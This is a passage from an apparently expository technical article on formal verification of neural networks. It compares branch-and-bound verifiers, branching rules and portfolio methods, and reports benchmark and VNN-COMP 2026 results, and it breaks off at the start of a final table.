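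The GPU accounts for only part of the gain. Using a better branching rule, β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds on Base with a GPU and 249 seconds on a single CPU core. These averages understate the GPU's advantage because they include timeouts. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the 3% of properties that timed out account for 108 of the 118 seconds. On Deep, where nothing timed out, the GPU was eight times faster.

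Branch-and-bound can process fewer cases in parallel as networks grow, because each case takes up more memory. Wang and colleagues processed 4,096 cases at a time on some small photograph classifiers, but only 10 on a convolutional network with 62,464 ReLUs and 8 on a residual network with 107,496.

A MILP solver may need far fewer nodes than a specialised verifier, because the linear programs in its tree account for split constraints automatically and cutting planes tighten them further. But each node takes much longer, and a specialised verifier also saves time by not recomputing every bound. Wang and colleagues computed the bounds on intermediate neurons once, before the first split, and then updated only those of the neurons they split. This left the bounds looser, but on most networks the extra speed outweighed that.

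### Splitting inputs instead of neurons

A verifier can also divide the input box. *A Unified View* proposed an algorithm for this, BaB-input, which cuts the box in half across its longest side. Each half is an ordinary box, so the verifier can rerun linear bound propagation on it without multipliers, which may tighten the limits of every neuron at once.

On the toy network, cutting at x₁ = 0 gives bounds of 1.33 for the lower half and 2.67 for the upper half. Cutting the upper half at x₂ = 0 gives 2.5 for both pieces, which is just enough. This again requires computing five bounds, though the neuron splits proved a tighter limit of 2.

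Input splitting works well on an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but networks that take images have far too many. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) therefore uses neuron splitting for large convolutional networks, and Ferrari and colleagues chose it for the same reason.

A small number of inputs doesn't guarantee a small tree. Zhou and colleagues verified a stability property of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor drone. The system has only six state variables, but the property covers a large range of each, whereas robustness properties cover a tiny box around one image. Standard α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days, while their improved version took about 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems.

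### Choosing the neuron to split

A good split raises the bounds of both new cases by a lot. Computing the improvement exactly for every unstable neuron would take too long, so BaBSR, the rule the 2019 paper introduced, estimates it roughly. An important part of its score is the height of the neuron's triangle at zero, u|l|/(u − l), times a measure of how strongly the output bound depends on the neuron's upper line. A neuron with a large triangle but almost no influence on the output therefore scores low.

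Filtered smart branching (FSB), from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), tries splitting each of the neurons with the best BaBSR scores and keeps the split with the best quickly computed bound. In Wang and colleagues' tests, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut the average number of branches on Base from 509,609 to 208,018 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats FSB as a special case of a broader approach that simulates splits before choosing one. It also describes the verifier Marabou's rule, which picks the neuron it estimates will most affect the total amount by which a relaxed solution violates the ReLU equations.

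DRG-BaB, the counterexample-guided method that Li and colleagues published in 2026, uses the failed proof to choose the next split. A linear bound over a box takes its worst value at a corner, which the verifier can find from the signs of the coefficients. If the real network satisfies the property at that corner, the relaxation of some neuron must be inexact there. DRG-BaB multiplies the gap between each neuron's upper line and its true output at that corner by the neuron's coefficient in the bound. On the toy network, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 is one of the worst corners. The upper line for a is 1 above its true output of 0 there, and the upper line for b is exact at 2, so DRG-BaB splits a.

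The score leaves out errors in the lower lines because the verifier can already reduce those by adjusting slopes. On the Base problems that both versions solved, scoring only upper-line errors cut the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578. Li and colleagues found an even larger effect when they replaced the relaxation's coefficients with the real network's gradients, which raised the average on Deep from 8 branches to about 311,000.

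The table compares the three rules inside α,β-CROWN, by average number of branches and average time.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| Wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| Base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |

DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 98% of the Deep problems, 93% of the Wide ones and 82% of the Base ones, but its average was worse on Wide, where a few hard problems needed very large trees. The median Wide problem took five branches or fewer with every rule. FSB produced the smallest trees on all three networks, but on Deep its trial splits took more time than they saved.

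### Choosing the case to examine next

The verifier also has to decide which open case to take first. BaBSR takes the one with the worst bound. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) introduces Oliva, a verifier that ranks cases by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. The ranking combines the bound with the number of splits so far, because more splits reduce the relaxation error and make a violation more likely to be real. One version of Oliva always follows the ranking, while another sometimes picks a lower-ranked case, mostly early in the search, to avoid committing too soon to an unpromising part of the tree.

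Across 690 problems on five networks, the version of Oliva that always follows the ranking had a median speed-up of 2.2 times over its baseline, with a mean of 7.3 and a maximum of 81. On the Base network, it solved 154 of 173 problems within 1,000 seconds, while the baseline solved 42. The gains came from false properties, where a single counterexample ends the search. On properties that held, Oliva was about as fast as the baseline, because a proof has to verify every case, whatever the order.

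The baseline was also weak, since it examined cases in the order it had created them instead of starting with the worst bound. Oliva solved far more problems than α,β-CROWN too, but Zhang and colleagues list only an eight-core processor and no GPU for these tests, so the comparison gives little evidence of how α,β-CROWN performs on GPUs, which it was designed for.

### Shrinking each case

Clip-and-Verify reduces the work within each case by tightening intermediate limits, which most BaB verifiers leave fixed after the start. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the limits can take 10 seconds per case. Their method re-evaluates the linear functions from the first pass over a smaller set of inputs, which takes 0.3 seconds.

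The constraints that shrink the set come from bounds the verifier has already computed. On the toy network, the first bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2, which proves the property wherever x₁ is at most 0.5 and leaves only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. Over this smaller box, a and b each lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new linear bound is y ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1), which never exceeds 2.4. The two bounds therefore prove the property without a split.

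Split constraints can shrink the box in the same way. In the example with z₁ and z₂, the condition z₁ ≤ 0 can hold only if x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 5/7. Over this smaller box, the upper bound on z₂ drops from 5 to about −2.7. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because a box can't represent a slanted constraint exactly. Complete clipping applies the constraint directly to each chosen neuron and gives the exact upper bound, −3. The second ReLU is therefore off throughout the case, the output is 0, and the verifier doesn't need the second split that β-CROWN made.

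For one constraint, complete clipping can find the best value of its single multiplier by sorting a list of candidates. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. On an ACAS Xu problem this took 0.0028 seconds per call, while Gurobi took about 2.5 seconds.

The next table shows the effect on three benchmarks that use input splitting. It gives the total number of subproblems and the total time for the properties that each version verified.

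| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million (281 s) | 3.1 million (151 s) | 1.5 million (169 s) |
| Stability of neural controllers | 142 million (115 s) | 92 million (99 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
| Networks for computer systems | 4.4 million (1,581 s) | 2.7 million (1,194 s) | 2.1 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems on the controller benchmark by 96% but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On the computer-systems benchmark, it was slower than no clipping. Relaxed clipping takes so little computation that it saved time on all three benchmarks. Only one extra property was proved across the three, on ACAS Xu.

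Clipping also helps when the verifier splits neurons. On residual networks for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced β-CROWN's average number of subproblems per verified property from 1,536 to 153 and raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126. Adding BICCOS's cuts raised that number to 131, out of at most 168.

### Why size is a poor guide to running time

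The time needed to compute each bound grows only polynomially with network size, but the number of bounds can double with each extra level of splitting. At β-CROWN's rate on Base, about 2,250 branches per second, a complete tree 20 levels deep would take about 15 minutes, and one 30 levels deep would take 11 days. A verifier 5,000 times faster could search only about 12 levels deeper in the same time.

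The depth of the search tree depends on how many unstable neurons matter to the property and how loose the bounds are. Tight bounds close a case after a few splits even if many unstable neurons remain. The number of parameters affects the tree only indirectly. With FSB, Deep needed an average of 41 branches and Base needed 208,018, although Deep has more than twice as many ReLUs. Each property has its own radius, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that neuron count alone is a poor guide to the number of branches.

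A widely cited rule of thumb from 2023 puts the limit of exact verification at about 100,000 neurons for networks trained for certification, and at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for other networks. Wang and colleagues' 2021 results already fit this rule poorly. The table shows the share of test images that CROWN certified without splitting, the share that β-CROWN certified with FSB, and the most that any verifier could certify.

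| Network | ReLUs | Training | CROWN alone | β-CROWN with splitting | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 510 | ordinary | 16.0% | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 1,610 | ordinary | 25.9% | 73.5% (95 s) | 91.1% |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,804 | adversarial | 1.0% | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 4,852 | adversarial | 35.9% | 46.3% (7 s) | 48.1% |
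| Photographs, wide convolutional | 16,634 | adversarial | 21.5% | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| Photographs, larger convolutional | 62,464 | adversarial | 42.1% | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |
| Photographs, residual | 107,496 | for certification | 24.1% | 24.8% (2 s) | 24.8% |

The network with 62,464 ReLUs is six times the limit for networks not trained for certification, yet β-CROWN left 3.4% of its images undecided. On the smallest network it left 14.3% undecided, even though a MILP solver computed some of the intermediate bounds. The residual network is weak evidence for the figure of 100,000, because CROWN alone certified nearly every image that could be robust.

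Later methods have helped more on some networks than on others. Using clipping and BICCOS with a limit of 200 seconds per problem, Zhou and colleagues certified 76.0% of images on the 4,804-ReLU digit classifier, half a percentage point below the maximum. On the 16,634-ReLU photograph classifier, they certified 51.5% and left 13.5% undecided. On residual networks for Tiny ImageNet, they verified 144 properties, out of at most 157 that could be verified. They describe these networks as substantially larger than the medium-sized ones in their tests.

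The share of images that a quick linear bound such as CROWN leaves undecided is a better, though imperfect, guide to how well splitting will work than the neuron count. CROWN left 12% to 13% undecided on the small and larger photograph classifiers, and splitting settled most of those. It left 44% undecided on the wide one and more than 65% on the fully connected digit networks, where many images stayed undecided after splitting. The convolutional digit classifier is the exception, because CROWN certified almost nothing but splitting settled all but 6% of the images. Running CROWN on a sample of inputs gives an estimate of the undecided share, and takes at most a few seconds per image on all of these networks except the 62,464-ReLU one, where it took 43 seconds on a CPU.

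## Which method proved most when all ran on the same networks?

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and chose their own networks, radii and time limits. Li and colleagues instead ran 17 verifiers on the same 14 networks for their survey. No verifier proved much in a minute per image about networks trained only to resist attacks. On networks trained for certification, IBP proved the most, even though it is the loosest of the main methods. The survey's advice on choosing a method by model size draws on this benchmark, but the results support only part of that advice.

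### Fourteen networks, one minute per image

The benchmark uses seven architectures for CIFAR-10 photographs, three fully connected and four convolutional, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons. Li and colleagues trained each one twice, once on adversarial examples and once with CROWN-IBP training, which rewards a network for having good bounds under the CROWN-IBP verifier. Every verifier had 60 seconds for each of the same 100 test images, at a radius of 8/255, and a timeout counted as a failure. If every image took the full 60 seconds, one verifier would need about a day for all 14 networks.

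The tables show how many of the 100 images each method certified. AI² is an early verifier that Li and colleagues class as branch-and-bound. The last column gives the number of images that the network still classified correctly under a 100-step gradient attack, and no sound verifier can certify more images than that.

| Trained on adversarial examples | MILP | AI² | CROWN | k-ReLU | IBP | Limit set by attack |
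|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A (50 neurons) | 19 | 19 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 22 |
| Fully connected B | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Fully connected C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Convolutional A | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| Convolutional B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Convolutional C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Convolutional D (about 200,000 neurons) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Total out of 700 | 20 | 34 | 30 | 17 | 0 | 208 |

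On the 50-neuron network, MILP and AI² both certified 19 images. Their agreement suggests that the attack missed counterexamples for the other three. On fully connected B, MILP certified only one image. That architecture is small by the usual definitions, with 310 neurons in its version for handwritten digits. The radius is a likely reason for the drop, since 8/255 is large for photographs and a larger radius leaves more neurons unstable.

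IBP certified no images even on the smallest network, where it can't have run out of time. On fully connected C and the two largest convolutional networks, none of the 17 verifiers certified any images, although up to 41% of them may be robust.

| Trained with CROWN-IBP | MILP | AI² | CROWN | k-ReLU | IBP | Limit set by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected A (50 neurons) | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
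| Fully connected B | 25 | 23 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 26 |
| Fully connected C | 0 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 30 | 34 |
| Convolutional A | 34 | 34 | 33 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Convolutional B | 36 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 35 | 39 |
| Convolutional C | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 40 |
| Convolutional D (about 200,000 neurons) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 31 |
| Total out of 700 | 122 | 140 | 122 | 82 | 217 | 232 |

After CROWN-IBP training, which adapts a network to interval bounds, IBP came within four images of the upper limit set by the attack on every architecture, so a slower verifier could certify at most four more. MILP certified one more image than IBP on convolutional B, tied with it on three networks and certified none on the rest.

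Convolutional B is also the clearest evidence against choosing a method by size alone. MILP certified 36 images on one copy and none on the other, although both have the same number of neurons. However, CROWN-IBP training reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. On the largest architecture, the copy trained this way classified 46% of them correctly, compared with 66% for the other copy.

The zeros are harder to interpret than the other scores because the tables don't separate timeouts from loose bounds. CROWN certified nothing on the copy of convolutional C trained with CROWN-IBP, while the CROWN-IBP verifier certified 32 images. CROWN may have timed out, since CROWN-IBP needs less computation, but the intermediate bounds CROWN-IBP takes from IBP may also have been tighter on this network. MILP's zeros don't show that it has a fixed size limit, since Tjeng and colleagues' solver handled a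 far larger photograph classifier at the same radius.

### The guideline

Li and colleagues give the following advice to someone who already has a network and wants to certify it.

| Network | Recommended verifier |
|---|---|
| Small, with ordinary or adversarial training | MILP, branch-and-bound or multi-neuron relaxation |
| Medium, with ordinary or adversarial training | branch-and-bound or multi-neuron relaxation |
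| Large, with ordinary or adversarial training | IBP or randomised smoothing, usually with trivial results |
| Trained for certification | the verifier that the training targeted |

Randomised smoothing certifies a modified classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The same survey gives the limits of 100,000 and 10,000 neurons for exact verification, but recent branch-and-bound results fit those limits poorly.

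The benchmark is good evidence for the advice on networks trained for certification, though it tests only one such training method. Its results also match the claim that IBP proves nothing useful about large networks not trained for certification. IBP did no better on the small ones, so the failure isn't limited to large networks.

MILP suits only models about as small as the 50-neuron network, at least at this radius and time limit. More time doesn't always help, as Liao and colleagues found with a 500-neuron digit classifier. For hard cases, such as networks trained without verification in mind, they recommend solving many small partial MILP problems instead.

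The k-ReLU results give no reason to prefer multi-neuron relaxation. k-ReLU certified more images than CROWN on one of the 14 networks, as many on seven and fewer on six. Timeouts almost certainly explain the six worse results, because k-ReLU's relaxation is at least as tight as DeepPoly's, and DeepPoly certified at least as many images as CROWN on every network. The time limit was one minute, and k-ReLU averaged more than 60 seconds per image on seven of the eight networks in Müller and colleagues' comparison.

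The guideline, however, recommends a different multi-neuron method, Active Set. Li and colleagues also write that multi-neuron methods can verify photograph classifiers of around 100,000 neurons more efficiently than exact methods. They cite PRIMA, which is not in the benchmark either. In the PRIMA paper's own evaluation, the method barely beat DeepPoly on the only network of that size.

The tables support the advice on branch-and-bound even less. They include only one branch-and-bound tool, AI², and none of the tools that the guideline cites, including β-CROWN. AI² had the highest total on the adversarially trained networks, but it beat CROWN by only four images out of 700. These results therefore aren't enough to confirm Li and colleagues' claim in a 2023 talk that branch-and-bound with linear relaxation is the "most scalable verification method so far".

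The time limits also differ. The guideline rules out exact and multi-neuron methods for large networks because they can't finish within a day per input, while the benchmark gave each verifier only a minute. Li and colleagues say they didn't test longer limits because they wanted to save time and energy.

The same study also found that certified robustness and strong attacks ranked defences in the same order on small and medium networks. Someone who only wants to know which of two defences is better may therefore not need a verifier, although an attack still gives no guarantee of robustness.

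Semidefinite relaxations were the least practical methods in the benchmark. They represent the products of neuron values in a matrix and relax the exact condition on that matrix to a convex one, which gives tighter bounds than the triangle linear program. Li and colleagues tried two versions, and neither certified anything on any network, even the one with 50 neurons. Even a specialised solver needs from several hours to a day for a network of about a thousand neurons, so Li and colleagues advise against these methods for now.

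### Eight exact verifiers on 79 networks

A later study, *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024), includes the branch-and-bound tools missing from the survey's benchmark. It compares eight exact verifiers on 41 digit classifiers and 38 photograph classifiers, all taken from earlier verification research. The researchers ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user would. The full results also appear in König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025).

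The study includes no dedicated MILP tool. König left out MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, because the common interface he used for the CPU tools didn't support it for robustness problems. His comparison therefore doesn't show whether MILP or branch-and-bound is better on small networks.

For each network, the tools had to decide whether each of 100 images was robust at a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255. They had up to an hour per problem, with five tools running on a single CPU core and three on a GPU. The table covers the networks that use only ReLUs, which gave 2,500 problems each for digits and photographs. A tool solved a problem if it proved robustness or reported a violation. The "alone" columns count the problems a tool solved that no other tool on the same type of processor did.

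| Tool | Runs on | Digits: solved | Digits: alone | Photographs: solved | Photographs: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
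| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |

No tool was best on both datasets. α,β-CROWN solved the most digit problems, but at least one of the other two GPU tools also solved each of those problems. BaDNB, which uses a dual formulation that runs well on GPUs, came last of the three on digits and first on photographs.

The photograph totals are a poor measure of certification. At least one GPU tool solved 2,364 of the problems, but only 102 of those were proofs of robustness, and the rest were violations. BaDNB produced 86 proofs and α,β-CROWN 61, while no CPU tool produced more than 26. On digits, most of the solved problems were proofs, and α,β-CROWN led with 2,143 to MN-BaB's 2,025.

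Many failures came from software limitations rather than the underlying method. Each CPU tool stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 photograph problems, usually because it couldn't handle the network's structure. Neurify missed many digit problems because it accepts images only in certain formats, and BaDNB failed on more than half of the digit problems for similar technical reasons. The number of problems that only one tool solved therefore depends on software compatibility as well as the strength of the algorithm.

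The radius also changed the ranking. Marabou, a descendant of Reluplex, was far behind most of the other CPU tools on digits at small radii but matched or beat them at large ones. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 digit problems that none of the other four CPU tools could solve, the highest such count among the five.

Far fewer methods worked on networks with other activation functions. On digit classifiers that use tanh, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 319. On the corresponding photograph classifiers, VeriNet solved none and α,β-CROWN solved 497. MN-BaB returned errors on all the tanh networks.

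A GPU costs more to rent than a CPU core, so König also compared the tools at equal cost. At the cloud prices he used, an hour on a CPU machine cost as much as about 77 seconds on a GPU machine. With that much less time, α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 digit problems, only two fewer than before, and BaDNB solved 2,217 photograph problems. The GPU tools were usually both cheaper and faster, and most of the problems they could solve took them little more than a minute.

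König found a different pattern when he applied the same analysis to the field's 2022 competition, where developers could adapt their tools to the problems in advance. α,β-CROWN was the only GPU tool to solve any problem that the others did not. He attributes the difference mostly to the choice of networks, since the competition used 17 for this task and his study used 79. Tuning may also matter. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that α,β-CROWN's developers adjusted an average of ten parameters for each competition benchmark. The paper's own tool, NeuralSAT, used no tuning and solved 95% as many of the large-network problems as α,β-CROWN.

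### Running several tools at once

If different tools solve different problems, a user can run several in parallel, a combination called a portfolio, and stop as soon as one finishes. König tested pairs of CPU tools, giving each tool half an hour so that a pair had the same total time as a single tool. On digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 problems, 1% more than the 1,799 VeriNet solved alone. On photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, 5% more than the 915 Neurify solved alone.

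In *Auto-Verify*, Spek (2023) built portfolios that also include GPU tools. On both image datasets, the portfolio with default settings combined α,β-CROWN, nnenum and OVAL-BaB, the toolkit that includes BaDNB. The portfolio and each single tool ran on the same machine, with 32 processor cores and two GPUs, for up to five minutes per problem. The table counts errors as unsolved problems.

| | Digits: total time | Digits: unsolved of 2,500 | Photographs: total time | Photographs: unsolved of 3,300 |
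|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 55,210 s | 99 | 168,240 s | 482 |
| nnenum | 59,715 s | 141 | 814,942 s | 2,701 |
| OVAL-BaB | 369,441 s | 1,199 | 631,454 s | 2,072 |
| Portfolio, default settings | 36,929 s | 92 | 152,958 s | 430 |
| Portfolio, tuned settings | 40,024 s | 104 | 265,894 s | 808 |

The default portfolio solved only a few more problems than α,β-CROWN, but it was 1.5 times as fast on digits and 1.1 times as fast on photographs. Much of the time saved on digits came from easy problems. nnenum, which runs on the CPU, was the fastest tool on 90% of the digit problems the portfolio solved, although it left more problems unsolved than α,β-CROWN when each ran alone.

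Tuning made the portfolio worse on both datasets. Spek gave an automatic search 24 hours per benchmark to choose tools and adjust their settings. That wasn't enough, because each trial can take minutes and settings that suit one network may fail on another.

Spek's results also reverse König's ranking on photographs. OVAL-BaB left more than 60% of the problems unsolved and α,β-CROWN left 15%, whereas in König's study BaDNB was well ahead of α,β-CROWN. Both studies used the same radius and networks from the same literature, but Spek used newer versions of the software and a shorter time limit. Even a careful ranking of tools can therefore go out of date quickly, so users are better off testing the current versions on a sample of their own problems.

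Portfolios have helped MILP solvers more. König, van Rijn and Hoos built a portfolio from several settings of the same solver, each suited to different problems. It cut average processor time by a factor of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and up to 10.3 for Venus, both MILP-based verifiers. No single setting could replace the combination. König's thesis chapter on this work, *Speeding Up MIP-Based NNV via Automated Configuration*, describes a setting that was 500 times faster than the default on one problem but timed out on another that the default solved.

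Algorithm selection avoids running everything in parallel by predicting which tool or setting will do best on each problem. *Per-instance Algorithm Selection for MIP-based Neural Network Verification* (Kareem, 2023) applies this to MILP-based verifiers. The prediction needs measurable features of the network, the input and the property. Network size may not be a useful feature, although it takes no computation to obtain. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* tried the number of nonlinear units and the number of layers as predictors of a verifier's running time and kept neither. It reports dropping most of its rejected measures because they correlated only weakly with running times or timeouts.

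## What can current verifiers finish, and on which networks?

Rankings of verifiers go out of date quickly, so the best guide to current tools is VNN-COMP, a competition that tests them every summer. In July 2026, the winner correctly answered 94% of the main-track problems, including every problem in the small-network benchmarks. Almost all the problems it left open involved image networks in which every pixel could vary.

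### How the competition works

An instance is one network, one property and one time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. In 2026, the average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across the main track's benchmarks.

The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers. Each team picks one of three machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU, and the other two have fewer cores and a single GPU with 16 or 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used the 24-gigabyte GPU.

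A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points, which cancels 15 correct ones, and a timeout, an error or an "unknown" scores nothing. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, for example, the verifier NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, which left it with −3,270 points and a score of zero.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers dropped an earlier bonus for fast answers that year, so a tool earned no extra points for speed as long as it finished in time.

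On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others get proportional scores. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. A tool can also score 100 without solving every instance. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights and activations are mostly limited to +1 and −1, the winner scored 100 by finding 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

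### Results by type of network

α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had every year since 2021. It scored 2,344 out of a possible 2,400 in the main track. The table gives its results on six benchmarks, based on the figures that Ladner and colleagues report. The ACAS Xu instances check ten safety properties of the collision-avoidance networks, and the others check that an image keeps its class.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs free to vary | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
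|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to 150,528 values | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

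Small networks are no longer hard enough to distinguish the best tools. Five benchmarks consist entirely of networks with fewer than 1,000 ReLUs: ACAS Xu, the sentence classifiers, two sets of neural controllers and a set of logic puzzles. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, both solved all 1,458 instances in them. α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds for an ACAS Xu property. When researchers first posed these properties, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

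The logic puzzles are random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half have no solution, so for those the verifier has to rule out every assignment of true and false values. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems, which shows that problems from a family that is hard in the worst case can still be easy at this size.

Verifiers start to leave instances unsolved just above the small band. The fully connected image classifiers have seven layers of 250 neurons, or 1,750 ReLUs, and the two best tools left 28 of the 180 instances unsolved. The short time limit, meant to encourage fast verification, may be partly responsible. Of the 152 instances that α,β-CROWN solved, 127 were counterexamples, so this benchmark tests attacks more than proofs.

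The residual networks are much deeper, with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, yet α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 89% of the Tiny ImageNet instances. Training with CROWN bounds made the CIFAR-100 networks easier to certify than ordinary networks of the same depth.

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Fifteen took between 9 and 26 seconds, which suggests they needed little or no splitting. The other three took 1,051 to 1,103 seconds, close to the time limit. Vibecheck proved 16. NeuralSAT and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, each proved only the 15 that α,β-CROWN proved quickly.

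VGG-16 is far above the limit that the 2023 rule of thumb sets for networks not trained for certification, but some of the properties being verified let only one pixel vary. Changing one pixel affects only a small patch of the early convolutional layers, so almost all the neurons in those layers keep a fixed value. The three slow instances are probably among those that let the most pixels vary.

The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned a proof for all 200 in about a second each, including those that α,β-CROWN could not settle in 100 seconds. Yet ACT proved only 35 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes images on which a strong attack succeeded, so it contains few counterexamples that could expose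 a wrong proof. Until someone confirms ACT's answers, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure for how many of these instances verifiers can prove.

### Free inputs matter more than parameters

α,β-CROWN left 208 main-track instances without an answer. All but two came from image networks in which every pixel could vary, although some of those benchmarks had been made harder on purpose.

By contrast, the tool did well on some very large networks with few free inputs. It solved all 32 instances on a set of networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. It solved 20 of 21 instances on the image generators, which have five inputs and up to 68 million parameters. It also solved all 194 instances on networks for computer systems, which have at most 308 inputs and up to 37 million parameters.

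Verifiers can handle a large number of inputs if each can change only slightly. One benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. All 5,376 input values can vary, but only within the narrow ranges this movement produces. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances.

Problems with few inputs can also be hard. One network in the main track has only 275 parameters and six inputs, and the properties to verify concern the stability of a simulated drone. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, but no other tool solved more than nine.

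Some details of the leading tools depend on problem size. α,β-CROWN adds a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN. PyRAT can split the inputs on smaller problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks. For transformers, α,β-CROWN extends branch-and-bound to nonlinear operations other than ReLU. Both tools still rely on fast bounds and a search, and problem size mainly affects what they split and whether they also call a solver.

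### Why a solve rate is not a certified accuracy

The solve rates depend heavily on how the instances were chosen. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses randomly picked images, excluding any that plain CROWN could prove robust. It includes some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. The Tiny ImageNet benchmark was filtered in a similar way.

The filter for the vision transformers was stricter. It removed every image that a CROWN-like method could easily certify and every image that an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts could break. Because the 123 proofs cover only images that remained, the share of ordinary test images that α,β-CROWN could certify may be quite different from 61.5%.

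Selection can make a benchmark much harder than the set of problems it is drawn from. To build another benchmark before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from six convolutional networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. He then chose ten problems per network: four that had taken up to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that had timed out.

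α,β-CROWN solved 38 of these 60 problems (63%) in the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes. It had solved 95% of the full set. The longer limit explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from deliberately choosing hard problems.

### What exact search adds

Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that shows how much a user can achieve without branch-and-bound. It begins with a gradient attack. If that finds no counterexample, it computes CROWN bounds and then the tighter α-CROWN bounds. If neither proves the property, it returns "unknown".

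SuperSimple solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track instances, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. More than half of SuperSimple's correct answers came from the sentence-classifier benchmark. Without that benchmark, SuperSimple solved 32% of the instances and α,β-CROWN solved 91%. The table compares the two tools on eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by SuperSimple | Refuted by α,β-CROWN |
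|---|---|---|---|---|---|
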